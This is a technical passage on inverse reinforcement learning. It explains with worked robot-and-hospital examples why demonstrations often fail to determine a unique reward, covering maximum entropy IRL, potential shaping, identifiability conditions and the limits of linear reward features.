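The maximum entropy model did slightly better than the choice-by-choice model on the taxi data. After it was trained on a fifth of the usable trips, its most likely path covered 78.8% of the distance that drivers travelled in 7,403 other trips, against 77.3% for the other model. Its average log-probability was also higher, at $-6.85$ against $-7.91$.

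### What is unique

Several papers describe maximum entropy IRL as resolving the ambiguity of IRL. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the maximum entropy principle as a common way "to obtain the unique reward function". Snoswell and colleagues write that their derivation gives "a unique reward parameter solution, thus resolving the reward ambiguity problem". *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also presents the method as a way to resolve this ambiguity.

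The derivation establishes a unique distribution over trajectories, but not a unique reward. Entropy is strictly concave, so only one distribution can have the highest entropy among those that match the features. If two rewards lead to that distribution, they have the same entropy, feature totals and likelihood, so the principle can't be used to choose between them. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues used the principle to resolve the ambiguity "in choosing a distribution over decisions", and called the recovery of the exact weights ill-posed. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also accurately describes the method as producing "a single stochastic policy that matches feature counts".

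Gleave and Toyer's derivation is mostly clear on this point, but it says the maximum entropy principle can "break ties between these reward functions". The principle can do this for rewards that lead to different policies with the same feature averages, but not for rewards that lead to the same policy. Gammelli and colleagues describe the result as a distribution over reward functions, but their formulas give a distribution over trajectories and a single list of weights. A true distribution over rewards would at least show how many candidates remain.

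We can say exactly when two rewards tie. Take deterministic transitions and a common starting state, where Gleave and Toyer prove that the causal-entropy model has the exponential form above even if the reward isn't linear. Let rewards $r$ and $r'$ have totals $R(\tau)$ and $R'(\tau)$, and normalising sums $Z$ and $Z'$. They give a trajectory the same probability when $e^{R(\tau)}/Z=e^{R'(\tau)}/Z'$, or

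$$R(\tau)-R'(\tau)=\log Z-\log Z'.$$

The right side does not depend on the trajectory, so if the two rewards tie, their totals differ by the same constant on every feasible trajectory. Conversely, if the totals always differ by a constant $c$, then $Z=e^{c}Z'$ and the constant cancels, so the rewards tie. With discounting, the same condition applies to the discounted totals. With several starting states, the constant may differ between them, because the model conditions on the starting state.

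The condition covers all feasible trajectories, including those nobody demonstrated, because $Z$ sums over all of them. Suppose the robot with four routes never takes the one that passes the person and crosses the wet floor. A reward of 0 for every route and a reward of 5 for only that route give the same total on every logged run. But under the second reward, the robot would take that route 98% of the time, so a hundred runs without it rule that reward out.

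With all four routes open, the two weights in the example are unique. Any pair of weights that fits equally well must give route totals that differ from ours by a constant. The route with neither feature has a total of 0 under any weights, so the constant is 0. The totals for the two routes with one feature each must therefore match ours, which means both weights do too. Snoswell and colleagues' claim holds in cases like this one, where no combination of features has the same total on every trajectory and the best weights are finite.

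It fails if we close the route with neither feature and the route with both. Every remaining trajectory then contains exactly one of the person and the wet floor, so adding any number to both weights changes all totals equally, and the earlier tie between a person and a hazard returns. It also fails with all four routes open if the person always sits by a window and the analyst adds a feature for windows. The two features then have the same total on every route, so only the sum of their weights matters, and the demonstrations fit a robot that likes windows as well as one that likes people.

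Vroman's method also cannot distinguish between two rewards with the same softmax policy, because both explain equally well why other behaviour would have been worse. She argues that having to explain this addresses the ambiguity, and it does exclude a constant reward whenever the demonstrations show a preference. Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a globally optimal reward for certain neural networks. "Optimal" here refers to the likelihood, which is the same for every tied reward.

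### How a program picks one answer

A program has to return one list of weights even when many fit equally well. Suppose the robot with only two routes takes the one with the person in 73.1% of its runs, and let $P$ be the model's current probability for that route. The gradient is $0.731-P$ for the person's weight and $0.269-(1-P)$ for the wet floor's weight, which is the same number with the opposite sign. Each step therefore raises one weight by as much as it lowers the other, so their sum never changes. The search stops when the person's weight is 1 above the wet floor's.

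| Starting weights (person, wet floor) | Final weights |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| 2, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| −2, 0 | −0.5, −1.5 |

The last row describes an agent that dislikes people, and all three rows fit the log perfectly. Because Vroman's algorithm starts from random weights, two runs on the same data could lead to different conclusions about the agent's motives. An analyst can easily test for this by running the algorithm from several starting weights. If the resulting rewards differ but have the same likelihood, the data do not determine the reward.

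Many programs also subtract a penalty for large weights. Ziebart and colleagues did so in effect in 2008, because their training algorithm acts much like a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Their reason, that averages from a finite sample are uncertain, is sensible but has nothing to do with motives. When several rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, though, the penalty can determine which one the program returns. A light penalty on the squares of the weights leads to a reward near $(0.5,-0.5)$ from any starting point, half helper and half avoider. A penalty on absolute size does not distinguish the helper's $(1,0)$ from the avoider's $(0,-1)$, because both have size 1.

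That balance depends on the units the engineer chooses for the log. If the log counts wet tiles and the route crosses two of them, the avoider needs a weight of only $-0.5$ per tile, half the size of the helper's weight, and the penalty on absolute size selects the avoider. If the log instead counted two seconds beside the person and one stretch of wet floor, the same penalty would select the helper, even though the behaviour is identical.

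Other methods restrict the weights directly. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require weights that are at least 0 and sum to 1. With one feature for the person and one for the wet floor, the only pair that fits our two-route robot is $(1,0)$. The method would identify the robot as a helper every time, because non-negative weights on these features can't represent a penalty. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the choice more explicit. It first describes the whole set of rewards that fit a policy, then prefers those with a simple structure. Simplicity may be a good guide for some tasks, but the analyst chooses this preference too.

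### A confident error

The opposite problem occurs when the rewards do not tie and the method strongly favors the wrong one. Suppose a demonstrator can go to a person, stay where it is or walk onto a hazard. It is an avoider, with a reward of 0 for going to the person or staying and a negative reward for the hazard. It is indifferent between the first two options but happens to go to the person in all 100 runs.

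The likelihood of these runs under an avoider's reward is low, whatever the size of the penalty. If the hazard's reward is $-b$, the probability of going to the person is

$$\frac{1}{2+e^{-b}}<\frac12 .$$

Even an enormous penalty only rules out the hazard and leaves the other two actions equally likely. The log-likelihood of 100 runs is therefore at most $100\log 0.5=-69.3$. A larger rationality constant doesn't help, because two actions of equal value always get equal probability.

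A helper with a reward of $a$ for the person and 0 for the other options goes to the person with probability $e^a/(e^a+2)$. With $a=1$ the log-likelihood is $-55.1$, which already makes the demonstrations over a million times more likely than under any avoider. With $a=5$ it is $-1.3$, and as $a$ grows it approaches 0, the highest possible value. Maximum entropy IRL gives the same answer, since the average for the person is exactly 1 and no finite weight can match it. If the analyst lets the person's and the hazard's weights both vary, the fitted reward will correctly penalise the hazard, but it will also include a strong attraction to people that the demonstrator doesn't have.

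An indifferent agent can make the same choice 100 times if it settles ties by a fixed rule. A program that takes the first of the highest-valued actions on its list will always go to the person if "go" comes before "stay", and a human may do the same out of habit. If the agent tossed a coin each time, the probability of this result would be about $10^{-30}$, and rejecting indifference would be correct. But under a fixed rule, the 100 runs give no more evidence than a single run, even though the likelihood counts them as independent.

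More runs of the same kind make the error worse. Each run roughly doubles the odds in favour of a strong helper, so about 30 runs overturn a prior belief of a billion to one that the demonstrator is an avoider. In the earlier table, where staying put was an option, the helper and the avoider could be told apart by how often they stayed. That test assumes that indifferent agents divide their choices evenly, and it gives the wrong answer when they don't. The error comes from the assumed model of choice, which a later section discusses in general.

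### Two experiments with grids

Vroman's thesis contains a milder case of the same inference. An expert crosses a five-by-five grid that contains puddles. The only demonstration is a path from start to goal that is as short as possible and touches no puddle. The reward features are ground, puddle and goal. Her method gives the goal the highest reward, ground a lower one and puddles the lowest. Under this reward, the path has a likelihood of 0.1662, or about one run in six.

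Vroman points out that the expert may simply have taken one of many shortest paths, but that the likelihood is highest if the expert avoided the puddles on purpose. A penalty for puddles makes the paths that cross them less probable, which makes the recorded path more probable. Suppose there were six shortest paths and three of them crossed puddles. An expert that didn't care about puddles would take the recorded path one time in six, and one that avoided them would take it one time in three. A factor of two is weak evidence, but the fitted reward still penalizes puddles and doesn't show how weak the evidence is.

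When a feature is missing from the demonstrations, maximum entropy IRL infers that the demonstrator avoids it. If a feature is never negative and its demonstrated total is zero, the gradient for its weight is minus the total that the model predicts. This is negative as long as the model gives any probability to routes with the feature, so without a penalty on large weights, the search keeps lowering the weight. For example, if a robot's few recorded runs include no people, but there were people on some of the routes it could have taken, the method will infer that the robot avoids them.

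In a larger experiment, Vroman compared seven methods on a 16-by-16 grid, divided into 16 square regions with one feature each. The expert's reward gave the regions random weights, 30% of the moves went in a random direction, and each demonstration was at most 60 steps long. With enough demonstrations, her method and an older one called policy matching found the policies with the highest value. Maximum causal entropy IRL gave its highest weight to the region that ranked second in the expert's reward. Its policy still had a fairly high value because that region also had a high reward, so judging the method by the reward it collected would have missed much of the error.

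An unfinished search is a more likely cause of this mistake than tied rewards. Vroman ran this method for 100 iterations and the other six for 1,000. The log-probability she reports for it, around $-200$, also suggests that the search was unfinished. If the figure refers to one trajectory of 60 steps, an agent that picked among the four directions at random would score $60\log\tfrac14=-83$. Weights of zero produce this behavior, so a finished search should have done at least as well. Tied rewards are probably not the cause because each square belongs to exactly one region, so adding the same number to all 16 weights leaves both the policy and the order of the regions unchanged. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against maximum causal entropy IRL, though it does show that a learner can perform well with a reward that ranks the demonstrator's goals wrongly.

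## Which rewards produce the same policy

An analyst who runs a fitting program from several starting points will find a few of the rewards that fit a log equally well. Cao and colleagues found a formula that gives all of them when the demonstrator follows a softmax policy and the environment is known. Later work covers demonstrators that never make mistakes, runs of limited length, and environments with infinitely many states.

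### A reward for every value function

Suppose the observer already knows the policy $\pi$ exactly, along with the transitions, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the constant $\lambda$, which is 1 divided by the rationality constant $\beta$. Choose any function $v$ that gives a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward $f$ makes a softmax agent follow $\pi$ and have $v$ as its value function:

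$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Half of the proof is a rearrangement. The denominator of the softmax formula equals $\exp(V(s)/\lambda)$, so

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda\big).$$

If we take logarithms, write $Q$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and solve for the true reward, we get the formula with $v$ equal to the agent's true value function $V$.

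The other half shows that any other choice of $v$ works just as well. Pick some $v$, compute $f$ from the formula, and let $V$ be the value function that an agent with this reward really has. We want to show that $V=v$. Let $g(s)=(V(s)-v(s))/\lambda$ be the discrepancy. Putting $f$ into the formula for the softmax value gives

$$e^{g(s)}=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,g(s')\Big).$$

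Let $G$ be the largest value of $g$. The average of $g$ over the next states cannot exceed $G$, so every exponent on the right is at most $\gamma G$. At the state where $g$ equals $G$, this gives $e^{G}\le e^{\gamma G}$. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, $G\le0$. The same argument at the state where $g$ is smallest shows that its smallest value is at least 0. The discrepancy $g$ is therefore zero everywhere, so an agent with reward $f$ has value function $v$ and policy $\pi$.

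The policy and the value function $v$ together determine the reward, but the policy alone does not restrict $v$. Since $v$ has one entry per state, this agrees with the earlier count of one free number per state.

In the three-cell example, the agent steps toward the person with probability 0.731, and $\lambda$ is 1. Nothing happens after the step, so the end cells have value 0. The formula then reduces to $\log\pi+v$, where $v$ is the value of the middle cell. The term $\log\pi$ is $-0.313$ for the step toward the person and $-1.313$ for the other step.

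| Value of the middle cell | Reward for the person | Reward for the hazard | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.687 | −1 | −2 | dislikes people, dislikes hazards more |
| 0 | −0.313 | −1.313 | logarithm of the policy |
| 0.313 | 0 | −1 | avoider |
| 0.813 | 0.5 | −0.5 | half helper, half avoider |
| 1.313 | 1 | 0 | helper |

Being in the middle cell is worth 1.313 to the helper but only 0.313 to the avoider. This value does not affect the agent's movements, because the agent is already in the cell when it moves.

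In the hospital corridor, the person reward corresponds to a $v$ of 2 beside the person, 1.80 at the junction and 0 elsewhere, while the turn reward corresponds to a $v$ of 0 everywhere. When $v$ is 0 everywhere, the formula always gives $\lambda\log\pi$, the reward of an agent that has no need to look ahead because all future states are equally good. Cao and colleagues describe the basic difficulty of IRL as separating immediate rewards from future ones. In this example, a robot that plans its way to a person can have the same policy as one that is rewarded just for turning left.

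The theorem applies to any policy that gives every action a positive probability, whatever produced it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same observation about maximum entropy models. If a bent wheel pulls a robot to the left in 83% of its runs, some reward fits this behaviour perfectly. So when the reward is unrestricted, a perfect fit is no evidence that the demonstrator was pursuing a goal.

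Cao and colleagues also tried this on a computer. They generated random rewards and transitions for a problem with ten states and five actions, computed the softmax policy for a discount factor of 0.95, and searched for a reward and a value function that would reproduce it. They ran the search from six random starting points. The learned policy matched the true one to within about one part in ten thousand in the comparison they plot, but the learned rewards did not match the true reward. Sampling error cannot explain this, because the program had the exact policy and the exact transitions. (Adding the policy for a second discount factor solved the problem, as a later section explains.)

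With real data, the reward is uncertain because of errors in the estimated policy as well as the ambiguity. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the policy first, then recovers a reward from it, and studies how errors in the first step affect the second. Because the formula contains a logarithm, the estimated reward is most sensitive to errors in the probabilities of rare actions. If a robot happens to step onto the hazard twice in 100 runs instead of once, the estimated reward for the hazard changes by $\log2=0.69$, more than half of the gap between the person and the hazard in our example.

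### Potential shaping

Any two rewards in Cao and colleagues' set are related by potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999 as a way to speed up reinforcement learning. A designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives a number to each state. The designer then adds to the reward for each move the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

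$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The reward here may depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on the state and action. Over a run of $n$ steps, the additions almost all cancel, because the agent gains each state's potential on entering and loses it on leaving:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

As the run gets longer, the first term on the right goes to zero. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the run started. No choice of actions can change it, so the agent has no reason to behave differently. (In a problem where runs end, the potential must be zero at the end, or the agent could gain by choosing where to finish.)

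Shaping lowers the value of each state by that state's potential, so choosing a new value function in Cao and colleagues' formula is the same as choosing a potential equal to the old value function minus the new one. If the potential is the agent's value function, the new values are all zero and the shaped reward, averaged over the next state, is the logarithm of the policy.

We can follow this through in the corridor. Start with the person reward and use its value function as the potential: 2 beside the person, 1.80 at the junction and 0 elsewhere. The rewards for leaving the junction become

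- $0.9\times2-1.80=0$ for turning left and reaching the person,
- $-1.80$ for turning left and stopping behind a trolley,
- $-1.80$ for turning right.

A left turn reaches the person nine times in ten, so its average reward is $0.1\times(-1.80)=-0.18$. The reward beside the person drops from 2 to 0. These values match those of the turn reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping preserves optimal behaviour in every environment. The earlier example, in which the turn reward sent the robot into the loading bay, is consistent with this because the turn reward was an average of the shaped reward. Before we averaged, the shaped reward depended on whether the robot reached the person. If the hospital moves the person to the right-hand corridor and we apply the same rule, reaching the person still earns 0 and other moves still earn $-1.80$, so the robot turns right. After averaging,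 turning left earns $-0.18$ wherever it leads. We calculated that average from the old building's transition probabilities, so it may be wrong when they change.

### What each kind of demonstrator leaves undetermined

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward are undetectable for several kinds of demonstrator. They allow rewards to depend on the next state, and this adds a further kind of change. They call it $S'$-redistribution: any change that leaves the average immediate reward of each action in each state as it was,

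$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R'(s,a,s')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')\big].$$

For example, we could raise the reward by 1 when a left turn reaches the person and lower it by 9 when a trolley stops the robot. Since $0.9\times1-0.1\times9=0$, the average reward for a left turn doesn't change, so the robot won't turn left more or less often. The averaging step in the corridor was also a redistribution.

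For a softmax demonstrator, Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution. This is consistent with the 2021 theorem. Cao and colleagues had noted that potential shaping alone does not describe all the rewards that produce a given policy in a fixed environment. When rewards depend on the next state, $S'$-redistribution accounts for the rest.

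The result holds for two versions of the softmax demonstrator. The maximum causal entropy policy, which we have used so far, takes into account that the agent will keep choosing at random when it computes each action's value. Skalse and colleagues' Boltzmann-rational policy computes these values as if the agent would act perfectly from the next step on, even though the agent will still choose at random. For a problem with several decisions, an analyst who assumes the wrong model will generally look in the wrong set of rewards. But the same changes connect the rewards within a set under both models, so switching models does not reduce the ambiguity.

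A demonstrator that always acts optimally leaves more undetermined. Skalse and colleagues assume that it takes every optimal action at least sometimes, so that an action it never takes must be worse than the ones it does take. (Without this assumption, a constant reward would fit any behaviour.) A new reward $R'$ then has the same optimal actions exactly when some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

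$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R'(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Psi(s')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every action, with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. $\Psi$ is the optimal value function under the new reward. The condition requires that every optimal action achieve this value and every other action fall short, but it does not say by how much.

In the three-cell example, an optimal demonstrator that always goes to the person shows only that the person's reward is higher than the hazard's. The gap could be 0.001 or 1,000. The softmax demonstrator goes to the hazard in 26.9% of its runs, and an observer can calculate from this frequency that the gap is 1. An imperfect demonstrator can therefore be more informative than a perfect one, provided that its mistakes become rarer as they lose more reward and the observer knows the exact relation between the two. Skalse and colleagues find the same effect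 in data where a person compares two runs, with a judge whose errors follow a softmax rule giving more information about the reward than a judge who makes no errors.

We can't tell from either kind of demonstrator whether the common level of the two rewards in the middle cell is the helper's or the avoider's. Softmax demonstrations narrow the possible reward pairs from a half-plane to a line, but the helper's and the avoider's reward pairs are both on that line.

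### Ambiguity relative to a use

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues make the point precise by treating both the data and the intended use as functions of the reward. Let $D(R)$ be what an observer would learn from unlimited data if the true reward were $R$, and let $U(R)$ be what the analyst wants to compute from the reward. The data are sufficient for the use when

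$$D(R_1)=D(R_2)\quad\text{implies}\quad U(R_1)=U(R_2)$$

for every pair of rewards. The remaining candidates may then differ in many ways, but they all give the same answer to the analyst's question.

If the hospital wants the best policy for the building where it recorded the demonstrations, demonstrations from a softmax agent are enough. Shaping and redistribution both preserve the optimal actions in that building, so the helper's reward and the avoider's reward produce the same optimal policy. Demonstrations from an optimal agent are not enough to predict how often a softmax agent would make a mistake, because they don't show how much better the best action is than the others.

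Using the reward in a different environment is much harder. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data leave $S'$-redistribution undetermined, the average reward in the new environment could be any number for every action whose transition probabilities change. Suppose trolleys now block the left-hand corridor half the time. Under the person reward, the robot should turn left in 71% of its runs. The redistributed reward pays 1 more for reaching the person and 9 less for meeting a trolley. This lowers the average reward for turning left by 4, and the robot turns left in only 4% of its runs. If we reverse the signs, the average rises by 4 instead and the robot turns left in 99% of its runs. In the old building, the robot turned left in 83% of its runs under all three rewards.

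This result is stark partly because the rewards may depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the reward depends only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute across next states. Restricting rewards to this form removes the arbitrary part of the error, but the turn reward already has this form and still fails when the hospital rearranges the building.

The hospital's question about a person who falls in an empty hallway is one of these difficult uses. Any question about why the robot acted as it did is another, because the answer has to be the reward itself, or at least whether it assigns the person a positive or negative value.

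### When the run has a known end

The formula with one free number per state applies to an agent that follows the same policy forever. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies runs of a fixed length with a constant reward function. An agent behaves differently near the end of a run than it does with many steps left, and that difference gives information about the reward.

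A model is *weakly identifiable* if the data determine the total reward of every possible run, up to a constant for each starting state, and *strongly identifiable* if they determine the reward of every action in every state, up to a single constant. Maximum entropy models with deterministic transitions and a single starting state are provably always weakly identifiable, as in the earlier derivation about tied totals. This leaves open whether the totals determine the individual rewards.

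This is a problem of linear algebra. Each possible run gives one equation relating its total reward to how often it uses each state-action pair. The individual rewards can be worked out if there are enough independent equations. Kim and colleagues turned this into a condition on a graph that has a point for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If an agent can get from any point to any other, then strong identification is possible, for long enough runs, exactly when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle.

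Suppose the agent in the three-cell example returns to the middle after each visit, for a reward of 0, and then chooses again. Every cycle now has an even length, because the agent alternates between leaving the middle and returning to it. The helper gets 1 more than the avoider on each departure, whichever way it goes. The length of the run fixes the number of departures, so the difference between the two totals depends only on that length, and no run, however long, can separate the helper from the avoider.

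Now let the agent also wait in the middle. Waiting is a cycle of length 1, so the condition holds. A single choice with this option still does not distinguish the helper from the earlier agent that dislikes standing still. That agent gets 0 for going to the person and $-1$ for going to the hazard or waiting. Suppose returning to the middle is worth 0 to both agents, there is no discounting, and $\lambda$ is 1. The two agents then choose as follows in the middle cell.

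| Moves left | Agent | Person | Hazard | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helper | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| 1 | Dislikes standing still | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| 2 | Helper | 0.322 | 0.119 | 0.559 |
| 2 | Dislikes standing still | 0.498 | 0.183 | 0.318 |

With one move left, the agents behave identically. With two moves left, the helper waits in 56% of its runs, since waiting carries no penalty and lets it choose again. The other agent waits in 32%, since it is penalized for waiting and prefers to use the second move to return. In this small problem, two moves are enough to determine all five rewards up to a constant. Kim and colleagues' general theorem guarantees this only for five or more moves.

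They conclude that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze with cheese, scents and traps should build the maze so that the mouse can stay where it is. They also give a fast algorithm that checks the cycle condition for any such problem.

Even strong identification leaves the reward's additive constant undetermined. If we subtract 1 from all the helper's rewards, including the one for returning to the middle, the resulting agent finds visiting the person neutral and everything else unpleasant. In any building, it ranks runs of a given length the same way the helper does. As long as the agent cannot affect the length of its runs, I see no practical reason not to treat it as a helper.

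The conditions also require the demonstrator to know how many moves remain and plan accordingly, and the observer to record the policy separately for each number of remaining moves. The reward must stay constant throughout. Cao and colleagues show that if it can change with time, many rewards again produce the same policy, because one can freely choose a separate value function at every step before the last. If a nurse becomes less willing to stop for people near the end of a shift, a method that assumes a constant reward would instead infer different preferences about everything else.

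Random transitions can make even the totals impossible to determine. In Kim and colleagues' example, every action is equally likely to send the agent to any state, and one state has a much higher reward than the rest. No action makes the agent more likely to reach that state, so it chooses every action equally often, as it would if all states had the same reward.

Cao and colleagues extended the result to some random environments. Their main requirement is that in each state, the agent have at least as many different actions as there are possible next states. Actions count as different only if none of them has transition probabilities that are a weighted combination of the others'. The building with random lifts fails this test because all its actions have the same transition probabilities.

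A related condition applies to agents that never stop, if the analyst assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Two states are *linked* if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues prove that the policy determines such a reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. In the example without waiting, the person's cell and the hazard's cell are linked to each other but not to the middle, and the helper and the avoider still have the same policy. Once the agent can wait, it can reach all three cells in one step from the middle, so all three are linked and the two policies differ. This result depends heavily on the assumption about the reward, which a reward for the act of turning left would violate.

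### Places the demonstrator never goes

These results all concern states that the observer can learn about. Skalse and colleagues add that if the data consist of recorded runs, they do not constrain the reward at all in states the demonstrator cannot reach from its starting points. Suppose every run of the hospital robot begins on the ground floor and the robot has no key to the lift. A reward for helping patients upstairs, a penalty for approaching them and indifference to them all fit the log equally well. If someone later gives the robot a key, how it treats those patients will depend on which of these the program happened to choose.

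For a softmax demonstrator, this freedom applies only to states it cannot reach. The demonstrator takes every available action with some probability, so with unlimited data it eventually visits every state it can reach. An optimal demonstrator also avoids some reachable states. The reward in those states can vary widely but not without limit, as Skalse and colleagues note, because a large enough reward would have made it optimal to visit them. If a robot that always chooses the best action never enters the loading bay, we can conclude that nothing in the bay is worth the trip, but we learn little else about what the bay contains.

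Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to very general spaces of states and actions, including continuous ones such as the position and speed of a car. In their setting, where runs have finite length and rewards may vary with time, two rewards lead to the same distribution of runs exactly when they differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next state, plus any change confined to state-action pairs that the softmax agent visits with probability zero.

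In a building with finitely many rooms, the state-action pairs with zero probability of being visited are the ones behind locked doors. In a continuous space, they also include single points. A car's speed is practically never exactly 50 km/h, so a reward could take any value at that speed without affecting the car's behaviour. This is harmless for most purposes. A whole region that the car never enters matters more, because somebody may later want to use the reward there.

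Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show how to find the undetermined directions when the reward is a weighted sum of features. They use the second derivatives of the method's loss, which measure its curvature as the weights change. A change of weights is undetectable exactly when the loss is flat in that direction. For the earlier robot, which could pass either a person or a wet floor, the loss is curved if we raise only the person's weight but flat if we raise both weights equally. The flat directions are the same at every setting of the weights, so an analyst can look for them before fitting the weights.

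Their main result is that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, apart from terms that vanish faster or grow very slowly. This measure of error excludes the flat directions, where the error need not shrink at all.

### The same result in economics

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice reached the central conclusion long before 2021. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* traces the first step to Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, who showed in 1993 that the probabilities of an agent's choices determine the differences between the values of those choices. In the softmax model with $\lambda=1$, this is

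$$\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(b\mid s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

The left side comes from the data. These differences do not determine the level in each state, which is a free number that Cao and colleagues call $v(s)$.

Kang credits the classical identification result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar's 2002 paper *Identifying dynamic discrete decision processes*. The result also applies to IRL because the economists' model and the maximum entropy model give the same distribution of behaviour.

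Kim and colleagues remark that this literature is not widely known among IRL researchers. Hotz and Miller's relation lets an analyst estimate a reward without re-solving the agent's whole decision problem for each candidate reward. This can save a lot of computation, but it does not reduce the ambiguity about which reward the agent has.

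## Linear rewards and behaviour that depends on context

The theorems in the previous section allow a separate reward for every action in every state. A program that learns from a limited log usually searches a smaller family of rewards, most often the weighted sums of features that Ziebart and colleagues and Vroman used. If the features are "near a person" and "person in distress", a weighted sum of them cannot favour both approaching people in distress and keeping away from everyone else.

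### One weight for two situations

The robot demonstrator from the earlier example meets one person per run. Its reward is $+1$ for approaching somebody in distress, $-1$ for approaching anybody else and 0 for keeping away. It approaches 73.1% of the people in distress and 26.9% of the others, and the log records who is in distress.

An analyst fits a reward with two features. The feature $n$ is 1 if the robot goes near the person, and $d$ is 1 if the person is in distress:

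$$r=w_n\,n+w_d\,d.$$

The robot's choice doesn't affect $d$, so the term $w_d\,d$ adds the same amount to both actions and cancels in the softmax formula. The probability of approaching is therefore $e^{w_n}/(e^{w_n}+1)$ whether or not the person is in distress. The best fit makes this probability equal to the overall rate of approaching in the log. If half of the people are in distress, the rate is 0.5 and the weight $w_n$ is 0, as mentioned earlier. If 80% are in distress, the rate is $0.8\times0.731+0.2\times0.269=0.639$ and the weight is 0.569.

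| Probability of approaching | In distress | Not in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Linear fit, half in distress | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Linear fit, 80% in distress | 0.639 | 0.639 |

The fitted weight depends on the proportion of people in the building who are in distress. If only 20% were, the weight would be $-0.569$, and the same robot would seem to avoid people.

The earlier guarantee about matching feature totals, which Rawat and Rust state for linear rewards, also fails here. In the evenly split log, the learner goes near people exactly as often as the demonstrator, but the demonstrator earns an average reward of 0.23 per run and the learner earns 0.

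Bending each feature separately doesn't help, because any reward of the form $f(n)+g(d)$ has the same defect. The missing part is an interaction between the two features, which we can measure by

$$\Delta=r(1,1)-r(1,0)-r(0,1)+r(0,0),$$

where the first number in each bracket is $n$ and the second is $d$. This is 0 for every sum of separate effects and 2 for the robot's true reward. A softmax policy determines $\Delta$ even though it leaves one free number per state, since raising both rewards for the same person by the same amount cancels out. It equals the log odds of approaching somebody in distress minus the log odds of approaching somebody else, here $1-(-1)$.

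The analyst can fix the model by adding the product $nd$ as a feature with its own weight $w_{nd}$. Weights of $-1$ on $n$ and $2$ on $nd$ reproduce both approach rates exactly. The analyst can usually tell from the log that the extra feature is needed. A typical log of 100 runs, half of them with people in distress, is about 66,000 times as probable under the new reward as under the best linear one. If people are in distress in 80% of the runs, the factor drops to about 1,300.

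The argument against the linear form assumes that the robot cannot change the person's condition. Suppose instead that approaching ends the distress, and that each run has a second step in which the robot has no choice. The reward is linear, with $-1$ for approaching and $-2$ for each step that the person spends in distress, and there is no discounting. Approaching somebody in distress then raises the total reward by 1, while approaching anybody else lowers it by 1, so the robot again approaches 73.1% of the time in the first case and 26.9% in the second. A linear reward can therefore produce this behaviour over several steps, though a robot with this reward dislikes approaching people and dislikes their distress even more.

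### When everybody in the log is in distress

If every person in the log is in distress, the features $n$ and $nd$ in the repaired form are equal in every run, so only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. The data fix that sum at 1 but do not determine the individual weights.

| Weights on $n$ and $nd$ | Description | Approaches a person in distress | Approaches another person |
|---|---|---|---|
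| 1, 0 | approach anyone | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | smallest squared weights | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| −1, 2 | approach only to help | 0.731 | 0.269 |

As with the two-route robot, a gradient search from zero and a light penalty on the squares of the weights both lead to the middle answer, here $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The resulting robot approaches 62.2% of people who would rather be left alone. The true weights incur a larger penalty because their squares sum to 5, compared with 0.5 for the program's answer.

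A numerical safeguard can introduce the same choice unnoticed. Over these runs, the covariance matrix of the two features has eigenvalues of 0.39 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which one weight rises as the other falls. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, truncate very small eigenvalues to keep their estimates of linear rewards stable. On our log, this truncation would remove that direction and return $(0.5,\,0.5)$. Truncation is safer in their setting, where one agent keeps changing the environment of the agent it observes, because varied environments leave fewer such directions.

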